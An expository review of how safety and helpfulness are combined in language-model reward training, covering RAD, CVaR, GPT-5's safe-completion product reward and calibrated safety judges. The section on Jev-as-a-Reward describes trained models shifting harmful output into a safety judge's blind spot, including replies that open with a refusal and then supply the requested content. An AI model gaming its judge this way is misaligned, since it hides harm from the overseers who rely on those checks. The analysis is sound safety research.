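Another option is to limit how often harm exceeds a threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove that an average limit leaves such failures possible even when no score is negative. For example, if 9% of scores are 11 and the rest are 0, the average is 0.99. That meets a limit of 1, although 9% of the scores are above 10. (The share can't be much higher, because an average of 1 with no negative scores allows at most 10% of them to reach 10. Once scores can be negative, even this restriction disappears.)

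One method is meant to keep a model safe while developers fine-tune it for a new task. It measures how far the log-probability of each of 5,000 safe example responses has fallen since fine-tuning began, and allows a fall of more than 0.1 for at most 5% of them. Such a rule depends only on whether each fall exceeds the threshold, so compressing the larger falls would make no difference.

But a count jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so training has no gradient to follow. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace it with a ramp that is never below the count. With the settings in their main experiments, the ramp is ten times the fall in log-probability, or zero if the log-probability hasn't fallen. The constraint then limits the average fall to 0.005, counting rises as zero, so the size of each fall matters again.

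Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, object to limits on frequency for the opposite reason, because such limits allow arbitrarily large violations as long as they are rare. Their method sets a separate limit, with its own multiplier, for every training example. On unsafe prompts, for instance, the probability of a refusal must stay above a minimum. Where a limit is too strict, the method relaxes it and applies a penalty proportional to the square of the relaxation.

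Squaring would help in the three-response example. Subtracting λ times the square of each positive harm score from helpfulness gives combined scores of 0, 2 − λ and 5 − 4λ, so the partial answer wins for any λ between 1 and 2. But squaring treats the full answer as four times as harmful as the partial one, when it is really 50 times as harmful. The result also depends on where the harm scale has its zero. If every harm score were 1 point higher, the squares for the partial and full answers would be 4 and 9, and the partial answer could not win for any λ.

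### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the whole distribution of the trained model's harm scores with the starting model's. The comparison builds on first-order stochastic dominance, where one distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely to produce a score above it. Since high harm scores are bad, the aim is for the starting model's distribution to dominate the trained model's.

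For example, a starting model gives partial answers half the time and full answers the other half. After training, it refuses 25% of the time, gives partial answers 50% of the time and gives full answers 25% of the time. The probability of scoring above 1.5 falls from 50% to 25%, and the probability of scoring above zero falls from 100% to 75%. The probability of scoring above a given threshold never rises, so the old distribution dominates the new one.

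Many pairs of policies cannot be compared this way. Suppose one policy always gives the partial answer (score 1), and another refuses half the time (score −2) and answers in full the other half (score 2). The second is less likely to score above zero but more likely to score above 1.5, so neither distribution dominates.

Exact dominance depends only on the order of the scores. If we replace −2, 1 and 2 with the true severities of 0, 1 and 50, every dominance comparison between two policies gives the same result. Exact dominance is therefore a strong safeguard against compression. If the starting model's learned scores dominate the trained model's and the scores are in the right order, average true severity can't have risen, however badly the scores are spaced.

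RAD pools the responses to all prompts into one distribution, so the order of responses must also be right between prompts. Comparisons within each prompt don't establish that order.

### What RAD's constraint measures

Because exact dominance leaves so many policies incomparable, Chittepu and colleagues replace it with a quantity that training can increase gradually. To compute it, sort each policy's harm scores from lowest to highest and match them rank by rank. Wherever the trained model's score is lower, record the gap, and wherever it is higher, record zero. The average of the recorded values is

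∫ max(Q_start(q) − Q_trained(q), 0) dq

where Q(q) is the score at rank q, so that Q(0.9) is the score that 90% of responses don't exceed. Training maximises helpfulness while keeping this quantity at or above a target κ. (To get usable gradients, Chittepu and colleagues compute a smoothed version of it, by treating the matching as the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other.)

The quantity adds up gaps between scores, so the spacing of the scores matters again. It also leaves out every rank at which the trained model got worse. Suppose the starting model always gives the partial answer, with a harm score of 1, and κ is 1.5. If the trained model refuses half the time and answers in full half the time, the lower half of its scores improves by 3 points and the upper half worsens by 1 point. The worsened half counts as zero, so the average is 1.5, which meets the target although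 the worst outcomes are now full answers.

In this example, training under the constraint leads to that policy. To reach 1.5, the model must refuse half the time. For the other half, a full answer gets the same score of zero as a partial one and is 3 points more helpful. The best policy under the constraint therefore raises average severity from 1 to 25.

RePO penalizes bad outcomes and gives no credit for very good ones, whereas RAD's constraint gives credit for improvements and doesn't penalize deterioration. Averaging the gaps in the other direction gives the deterioration, which is 0.5 here. Subtracting that from the improvement of 1.5 gives the fall in the average harm score, which is 1. With true severities, the improvement would be 0.5 and the deterioration 24.5. Requiring zero deterioration would enforce exact dominance, and the spacing between harm scores would then not matter.

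Chittepu and colleagues prove that risk falls by at least κ minus the deterioration, so the full reduction of κ is guaranteed only when nothing gets worse. They acknowledge this gap and expect the deterioration to approach zero as training converges, but the constraint doesn't require it to.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

RAD can give some ranks more weight than others. The weights come from spectral risk measures, which are used in finance to summarise possible losses in one number. Such a measure is a weighted average of the sorted scores,

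∫ w(q) × Q(q) dq

in which the weights w(q) add up to 1 and never decrease towards the worse outcomes. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Weights of w(q) = 2q rise steadily with rank. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth gives the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, known as conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR.

The table applies these three measures to the mixed policy, which refuses half the time and answers in full half the time. If the policy always gave the partial answer, every cell would be 1, because that answer's learned score and true severity are both 1.

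| Weights | Mixed policy, learned scores | Mixed policy, true severity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 25 |
| Rising (2q) | 1 | 37.5 |
| Worst tenth only | 2 | 50 |

By true severity, the mixed policy is worse than the partial answer on every measure. By learned score, it looks better on the ordinary average, equal with rising weights, and worse only when all the weight is on the worst tenth. Putting more weight on the worst outcomes can therefore make up for some compression. A direct limit of 1 on the average of the worst tenth would select the partial answer every time.

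But the weights depend on an outcome's rank, not its severity, and better outcomes can still offset worse ones within the tail. For example, a policy might answer in full 4% of the time and otherwise refuse. The worst tenth of its outcomes contains four full answers for every six refusals, so the average learned score there is −0.4. The measure rates this policy as much safer than always giving the partial answer, although its average severity is 2 and the partial answer's is 1.

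Researchers had already used CVaR to train language models. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to the worst outputs of models trained to avoid negative or toxic text. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model whose users can choose what share of the worst outcomes counts. Their method takes the worst responses to each prompt separately and averages over prompts. This protects against a rare bad response to an ordinary prompt, but unlike RAD's pooled distribution, it lets good results on most prompts offset terrible ones on a few.

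### RAD on BeaverTails and HarmBench

Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on BeaverTails data with seven sets of weights, repeating each run three times. They set κ to 10. Since the starting model's average harm score was about zero, they gave Safe RLHF a comparable limit of −10. They used the cost model from training to count safe responses to BeaverTails test prompts, and GPT-4o-mini to judge which of two responses was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

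| RAD weights | Safe responses, BeaverTails | Wins against Safe RLHF, HarmBench | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst tenth only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Rising (linear) | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Rising (power) | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Rising (exponential) | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| Rising (Wang) | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |

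Safe RLHF's rate on BeaverTails was 93%, and the starting model's was 55%. Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD's models as consistently safer than the baselines, but the version with equal weights and the one with all the weight near the 90th percentile didn't beat Safe RLHF. Those two versions' results also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 percentage points.

RAD uses a different training algorithm from Safe RLHF, which could itself have changed the results. But the equal-weight version of RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so the gains of the other versions probably come from the extra weight they put on the worst outcomes.

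The version that weights only the worst tenth shows the trade-off most clearly. Its average harm score was higher than Safe RLHF's, yet 97% of its responses were safe. It produced fewer scores above zero, but also fewer very low scores, which make little difference to preventing harm. It also won fewer helpfulness comparisons against Safe RLHF, according to the reward model. The power, exponential and Wang versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF and nearly as safe as the worst-tenth version.

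On HarmBench, the power and exponential versions lead Safe RLHF most clearly, by 8 to 10 percentage points. The worst-tenth version's lead of 3.7 points is smaller than the variation between its runs. These results deserve more weight than the BeaverTails ones because the judge wasn't the model that supplied the training scores, though pairwise verdicts again don't measure how severe the harm is.

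## Multiplying helpfulness by safety in GPT-5

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, whereas fixed weights, multipliers and penalties all subtract harm from helpfulness. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) calls this method safe-completion training. Trained models give each response two grades between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and the reward is the product of the two. Unlike a harm score, the safety grade is higher for safer responses, so 1 is the best value and 0 the worst.

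### From judging the request to judging the response

OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o3, learned to answer a request in full or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two prompts for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 gave figures and a parts list when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused the version that sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 did not give the figures even for the first prompt. Instead, it pointed to the standards for professional displays and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

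Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt and OpenAI's written rules for that kind of request, and responds with a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational details, or a refusal with alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then fine-tunes the new model on the remaining answers and the reasoning behind them, but leaves the rules out of the prompt so that the model has to learn them.

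The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

helpfulness × safety

A response that fully complies with the rules gets a safety grade of 1, a "severe or definitive" violation gets 0, and borderline violations of low severity fall in between. A response can get a high helpfulness grade for direct help, which means doing what the user asked, or for indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal with useful alternatives.

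OpenAI also rewrote its rules on illicit behaviour to focus on whether the response would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the user wanted instructions for wrongdoing. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a detailed guide. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

According to OpenAI's public summary, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the penalty grows with the severity of the violation. But any "severe or definitive" violation gets a grade of 0, the maximum penalty, so a clear breach of a minor rule could be penalized as heavily as a plan for a massacre. The grade therefore mixes severity with confidence that the response breaks a rule.

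### What a product tolerates

The numbers in this example are invented, and separate from the three-response example.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Full answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The partial answer has the highest product by a small margin. Halving every safety grade would halve every product and leave the ranking unchanged, as would halving every helpfulness grade. The ranking of answers to each prompt would stay the same even if the factor differed from prompt to prompt. A developer therefore doesn't need to set an exchange rate between the two grades, but also can't make the model more cautious by multiplying the safety grades by a constant.

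Moving the zero on either scale does change the ranking. If every safety grade were 0.15 lower, the refusal would score 0.34 and the partial answer 0.33. If every helpfulness grade were 0.1 higher, the refusal would score 0.50 and the partial answer 0.49. A weighted sum has the opposite weakness, because its ranking depends on the unit and not on the zero. A product makes sense only if both grades are on a ratio scale.

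What counts as zero helpfulness matters most for refusals. If a bare refusal had a helpfulness grade of 0, the product of its helpfulness and safety grades would also be 0, and a full answer with a safety grade of 0.01 would score higher. Giving credit for indirect help prevents this if the refusal offers something useful.

Without that credit, the full answer scores highest in the three-response example. Dividing the helpfulness scores by 5 gives 0 for the refusal, 0.4 for the partial answer and 1 for the full answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, their learned harm scores of −2, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of a "safe" label of 0.88, 0.27 and 0.12. The products are 0, 0.11 and 0.12. If safety instead fell in proportion to true severity, from 1 for the refusal to 0 for the full answer, the partial answer would score highest, at 0.39.

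No amount of helpfulness can outweigh a safety grade of exactly 0. In the new example, errors in ranking severe harms therefore don't change which answer wins, as long as the grader gives them all 0. The risk is that the grader gives the full answer too high a grade, since that answer wins with any safety grade above 0.42. The refusal wins if the partial answer's grade falls below 0.67.

Compression makes the first error more likely. Suppose the grader reports the square root of the correct safety grade, so 0.3 becomes 0.55. The partial answer's product rises to 0.50, and the full answer now scores higher if its correct safety grade is above 0.25. With an accurate grader, that grade would have to be above 0.42.

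A product can still select middle options that a weighted sum can't. If the full answer's safety grade were 0.3, the partial answer would be a third of the way up the range in helpfulness but 43% of the way up the range in harm, so no fixed weight would favour it. It would still have the highest product, at 0.42 compared with 0.40 and 0.30 for the other two options.

### When a zero isn't enough

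Training maximises the average reward, so it can favour a dangerous answer if the grader misses the danger often enough. Suppose the full answer is dangerous, but the grader detects this only half the time. It gives the answer 0 when it detects the danger and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.5, which beats the partial answer's 0.42. The partial answer would win only if the grader detected the danger more than 58% of the time. This threshold is the same for moderate and catastrophic dangers because no grade can go below 0. If the harm score had no upper limit, the penalty for one detected catastrophic response could be large enough to offset many undetected ones.

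A KL penalty also leaves some probability on responses with zero reward. If the starting model gave the three responses equally often and β were 0.1, the trained model would give the partial answer 55% of the time, refuse 45% and answer in full 0.8%. Training on the logarithm of the product, which the log-sigmoid transformation produces when the grades are probabilities, would give the full answer zero probability.

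Developers who want more caution can raise the safety grade to a power. Squaring it in the example reduces the partial answer's product to 0.29, so the refusal scores higher. *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), which adjusts a chatbot's prompts while it is in use, combines quality and safety in a similar weighted product. It also sets the reward to zero whenever a response violates a minimum standard of safety. This cut-off stops moderately unsafe responses from winning on quality, but the threshold has to be set correctly.

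### Two pairs of models

Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two ways. In a controlled experiment, they trained two models that differed only in their safety training, using a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. That comparison is closer to real use but harder to interpret, because the two models also differ in design, training data and general ability.

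The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model classified the prompts by intent as benign, dual-use (unclear purpose) or malicious. It marked each response as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's rules, and graded the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scored 1, safety education 2, a partial answer or concrete alternatives 3, and a full answer 4.

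In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones, though it fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than 1 point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 for all three kinds of intent, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful.

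The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts mostly reflects better refusals. Explaining the risks instead of just refusing adds 1 point on this scale, and offering an alternative adds another, without giving the user harmful information. Because helpfulness is averaged over safe responses alone, the averages for two models also cover different responses. A model that replaced dangerous full answers with safe partial ones would add grades of 3 to its average, and might look less helpful than a model whose dangerous answers weren't counted.

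Human reviewers reached similar verdicts. Three to five of them compared the models' responses to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They didn't see OpenAI's rules, and used their own judgment to rate safety from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe).

| Model | Rated 2 or 3 for safety | Average safety rating | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 2.51 | 30% |
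| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 2.57 | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 2.46 | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 2.59 | 56% |

Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. This is good evidence that the improvement isn't limited to higher scores from OpenAI's own graders, though reviewers without specialist knowledge may miss dangerous details in a technical answer.

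### Milder failures

OpenAI's evaluation also measured how bad the remaining failures were, unlike the safe rates that other researchers reported for Safe RLHF and RePO. A reasoning model that was not given OpenAI's rules graded the harmfulness of each unsafe response as negligible, low, moderate or high. In both pairs of models, safe-completion training shifted failures from moderate and high harm towards negligible and low harm.

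Yuan and colleagues tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses, 3.7% were highly harmful and 11.0% moderately harmful, a total of 14.7%, compared with 42.7% for o3. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe responses, so its rate of serious failures fell by more than these percentages suggest. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was about equal, helpfulness rose by roughly half a point, and the failures again became milder.

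The share of unsafe responses that are serious can fall even when the number of serious ones doesn't. If one model gives 10 unsafe responses, 4 of them serious, and another gives 4 serious and 20 mild ones, the share falls from 40% to 17%. Yuan and colleagues address this in an appendix that counts failures as a share of all responses, and again find a shift towards milder harm. In the human ratings, the share of responses rated 0 for safety fell by 33% in the controlled pair and by 50% from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking.

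The severity levels are harder to interpret because they combine how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. A response counts as negligible if harm is extremely unlikely, and as high if the worst case is severe. A list of household cleaners that give off poisonous gas when mixed fits both descriptions. A shift from high to low could therefore mean that the possible harm became less severe, less likely or both. The levels are also ordinal, so they can't show whether one remaining high-level failure outweighs a hundred low-level ones.

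### What the comparison leaves open

The results support safe-completion training as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of multiplying helpfulness by safety. The two models in the controlled comparison were fine-tuned on different example answers as well as trained with different rewards, and the new reward makes several other changes, including giving credit for indirect help. Better example answers could have produced much of the improvement without multiplication. Comparing the product with a weighted sum of the same two grades would show what multiplying adds.

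No experiment varied the calibration of the safety grade either. To measure its effect, OpenAI could train one model on the original grades and others on distorted versions, such as their square roots or the grades rounded to 0 or 1. If the model trained on rounded grades performed equally well, the gradual penalty for severity would contribute little.

*OpenSafeIntent*, an outside test by Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how far off automated severity grades can be. It used benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, graded the responses of 20 models on a severity scale that also ran from 0 to 3. On dual-use prompts, Claude's grades differed from those of human annotators by 0.78 on average, while the annotators differed from one another by 0.56. The average signed difference was −0.71, so nearly all the error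 was in one direction. On benign prompts, Claude's grades differed from the annotators' by only 0.17 on average.

A shift of this kind misplaces the zero point, and multiplying helpfulness by safety is not robust to that error. The shift was largest on the prompts for which OpenAI designed safe completions. OpenAI's graders may be more accurate. The four annotators were computer science undergraduates, so their grades are not a perfect standard either.

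Uppaal and colleagues also question whether partial answers are a safe compromise. Across models, the judge marked 58% of high-level answers to dual-use prompts as unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. It marked 19% as unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and answered that concretely. Models may choose high-level answers on riskier prompts, so the comparison doesn't prove that leaving out detail makes an answer more dangerous. But an answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. In the example above, if the partial answer's safety grade should be 0.6 instead of 0.7, training rewards the partial answer when it should reward a refusal.

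Uppaal and colleagues also scored models by multiplying helpfulness by safety, but with a safety grade of either 0 or 1. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.56 against an average of 0.42, although it had also generated the test prompts. Its score still depended on wording. Across five versions of the same dual-use prompt, its best and worst scores differed by an average of 0.27. Among safe responses alone, the difference was 0.08, so most of the variation came from answers switching between safe and unsafe. When they showed GPT-5.4 the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked how one should respond, it often recommended a limited answer or a refusal.

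Safe completions also seem rare when prompts include images. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of the models tested, but it averaged only 7.9%.

### Whether later models use the method

OpenAI used safe-completion training in the GPT-5 models it released in August 2025. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking probably had some form of the training too. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as largely the same, and its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the measures for GPT-5.4 Thinking as similar to those for its predecessors.

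Later models can still refuse most prompts in areas where the rules are strict. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 directly refused 87.2% of dual-use biology prompts and partly complied with 6.8%. This is consistent with multiplying helpfulness by safety, because a slightly lower safety grade for partial answers can be enough to give refusals the higher reward.

The evidence for OpenAI's newest models is less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section headed "Safe Completions" and reports a "safe completion rate". But this rate only measures whether responses and actions stay within the rules, so a bare refusal would count as a safe completion. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called a nearly identical measure "not_unsafe".

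Astra has a more flexible safety boundary. OpenAI trained it to follow a stricter standard in high-risk situations, which covers a wider range of dual-use biology prompts. Under the ordinary standard, its safety score on such prompts was 0.970, up from 0.911 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its score for not refusing harmless biology prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978. The card describes safety training for biology and cybersecurity but doesn't include a formula for the reward. OpenAI clearly still wants models to help within limits, but it may have changed how it combines the grades.

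## Using the probability of harm as the reward

GPT-5's safety grade puts responses on a scale between clearly safe and clearly unsafe. A simpler option is to estimate the probability that a response is harmful and use one minus that probability as the reward. Anyone with labelled responses can check these estimates. If a judge model gives 200 responses a 10% probability of being harmful, about 20 of them should be harmful. A judge that passes this check at every probability level is calibrated in the statistical sense, but it can still be badly miscalibrated for severity.

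### What calibration error measures

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains step by step. Sort the judge's verdicts into bins by confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of verdicts that are correct. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_bin / n) × |accuracy − confidence|

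Suppose 1,000 verdicts fall into two bins. The first has 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 98%, and 97% of them are correct. The second has 200 with an average confidence of 70%, and 60% of them are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.028. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also describes the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin (0.10 here).

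Severity doesn't appear in either formula. Like the classifier in Certifiable Safe RLHF, a calibrated judge can give a slur and a bomb recipe the same probability of harm, and so the same reward. Among 1,000 responses that the judge gives a 2% probability of harm, we would expect about 20 to be harmful, and each of those earns a reward of 0.98 whether it contains an insult or a recipe for nerve gas.

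In the three-response example, this reward is the probability of a "safe" label, which is again 0.88 for the refusal, 0.27 for the partial answer and 0.12 for the full answer. Converting scores to probabilities compresses them a little more, moving the partial answer from 75% to 80% of the way from the refusal to the full answer.

Real safety classifiers show a similar pattern. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 988 responses that people had sorted into four severity levels. Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, flagged 10% of responses at the mildest level, 46% at the next, 77% at the third and 75% at the most severe. It separated mild harms from serious ones, partly because many safety policies allow the mildest responses, but not serious harms from the worst ones. For 56 of 279 prompts with several responses, its probabilities put the responses in the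 wrong order of severity.

### Jev as a safety judge

Jev is a commercial model that the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. A program sends it a question with a fixed set of answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. According to *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), TypeSafe says it trained Jev specifically for calibrated decisions but has not published the model's design, training data or reward.

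*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used Jev to train two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for 300 steps. At each step, the model wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts, and GRPO compared the responses to the same prompt with one another. About 40% of the prompts were harmful requests. The rest were ordinary instructions and harmless requests that sound alarming.

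For a harmful request, Jev estimated the probability that the response "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society", and the reward was one minus that probability. For other prompts, the reward was one minus the probability that the response was a refusal. One variant added a helpfulness rating on these other prompts. Another made the harm reward binary: 1 if the probability of harm was below 50%, and 0 otherwise.

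Helpfulness is therefore never traded off against harm within a single response. On a harmful request, helpfulness adds nothing to the reward, so a refusal gets the highest reward regardless of how severe the harm from other responses would be. The two goals conflict across prompts, because the same network has to learn to refuse some requests and answer others.

Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses for measurement only. Their scores were not part of the reward, so training did not directly reward the chat models for exploiting the scorers' errors.

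### One in nine harmful responses

Before training anything, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on 1,609 responses that people had labelled. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.014. They set a confidence threshold of 93%, above which a developer would accept Jev's verdict without asking a stronger judge. About 1,300 verdicts were above the threshold, and 30 of these (2.3%) were wrong, well below the 7% that a confidence of at least 93% allows.

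But all 30 confident errors were harmful responses that Jev passed as safe, or 11% of the 267 harmful responses in the data. This is compatible with calibration because harmless responses were five times as common, and correct verdicts on the harmless ones keep the overall error rate low.

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were better calibrated than other judges, with ECEs of 0.049 and 0.056, but they also made such misses. When each judge referred its least confident 19.4% of verdicts to a stronger judge, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 10.9% of harmful responses and WildGuard 12.4%. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev missed, though it would have missed only about 3 of them if the two judges' errors were independent. Raising Jev's threshold to 99% cut its misses to 1.9%, but would have sent 63% of all responses to the stronger judge.

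### Where the remaining harm went

A model trained on Jev's probabilities might learn to write the kind of harmful response that Jev misses. To check for this, Lee and colleagues compared the first 50 steps of training with steps 150 to 299. The table shows the two main Llama runs for each reward. Qwen3Guard classified the responses to harmful requests as harmful or not.

| Reward | Harmful responses | Harmful and confidently passed by Jev | Share of harmful responses that Jev passed |
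|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14.3% → 18.1% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 12.5% → 32.1% |
| Yes/no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14.1% → 23.9% |
| Yes/no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10.3% → 30.2% |

Under the probability reward, both kinds of harm became rarer, but the harm that Jev could detect fell faster. Confidently passed harm fell in all 11 runs, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. With gpt-oss as the reference, it fell in ten. Confidently passed harm's share of the remaining harm rose in most comparisons.

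Under the yes/no reward, the amount itself rose significantly in both runs. This met the study's criterion for "escape", in which the model moves harm into the judge's blind spot. A likely reason is that a response with a 6% probability of harm earns the same yes/no reward as a refusal with 1%. The probability reward is slightly higher for the refusal, and GRPO magnifies this difference when it divides by the spread of rewards within the group.

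Lee and colleagues instead emphasise that with yes/no rewards, all eight responses got the same reward in 92% of groups, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward, and the model learns nothing from such groups. They add that the signal from the remaining groups was too large, because the standard deviation of rewards in those groups was about 0.41 instead of 0.06. But their training normalised rewards within each group, which should cancel most of that difference, as well as most differences in severity between prompts.

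A probability reward doesn't always prevent escape. When WildGuard supplied the probabilities instead of Jev, confidently passed harm, as judged by gpt-oss, rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses in one of two runs. Most of the responses behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard marked only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a study that used only Qwen3Guard as its reference would have missed the problem.

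### What human reviewers found

Two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of these 60. The reference judges therefore seem to overstate how much harm Jev confidently passes. Lee and colleagues estimate that they overstate it by a factor of seven to nine.

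The human labels are also uncertain. For 20 of those 60 responses, at least one reviewer chose "harmful", but the two reviewers never both called a confidently passed response harmful. The audit also can't confirm the trends in the table, because it covered only the end of training and none of the yes/no runs.

In all, ten confidently passed responses were harmful according to the final labels. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge in some runs, caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught one, so referring more cases to a stronger model would have helped little with these. Nobody graded how harmful the ten were.

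### Safety, refusals and helpfulness

The trained models were also evaluated on standard benchmarks. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, OR-Bench-Hard measures how often it refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to the original model's. Each cell gives the results from both runs.

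| Model and reward | HarmBench attack success | Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Yes/no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Probability plus helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
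| Probability plus helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

The probability reward with a helpfulness term worked well on Llama. Attack success fell from 28.7% to at most 3.3% in both runs, and the answers improved. These figures are for the final step, though, and one run was at 11.0% a hundred steps earlier. Without the helpfulness term, the reward discouraged refusing ordinary requests but did not encourage answering them well, and the average AlpacaEval answer shrank from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other.

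Over-refusal remained a problem, especially on Qwen, where one run refused 70% of the harmless prompts even with the helpfulness term. The two Qwen runs differed so much that it is hard to attribute any one result to the reward.

The yes/no reward also lowered attack success, so HarmBench alone would not have shown the rise in confidently passed harm. HarmBench also counts every successful attack equally. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) describes a filter that reduced the yes/no success rate of attacks on tool-using AI agents to zero, but in 2% of episodes the agent still reached level 4 on a severity scale that starts at 0.

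### When a wrong reward helps

Whether a wrong reward does damage depends on which responses the model already tends to write. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this for policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. They assume one prompt, a fixed list of responses and exact gradients. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable score (a logit), which determines its probability and changes at the rate

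probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

A common response with a fairly good reward can therefore gain probability faster than a rare response with an excellent one. In one experiment, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 50%, and three bad responses with a reward of −1 share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so the mediocre response's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.4 and the best one's at 0.05. The model settles on the mediocre response and takes a long time to move away from it.

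If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward falls to −0.9. The best response's logit then rises at a rate of 0.095 and the mediocre response's logit falls, so the error helps. The paper's main theorem is that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best response starts out rare enough.

By the same rule, a wrong reward usually makes little difference if it is below the average reward, since the response loses probability anyway, or if the model hardly ever writes the response. An error does damage when it gives a bad response the highest reward, or a middling reward that leads the model to favor that response for a while and delays its learning of better ones.

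Shang and colleagues also trained models to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for satisfying just one could leave the model stuck satisfying only the easy one. When they rewarded the model only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

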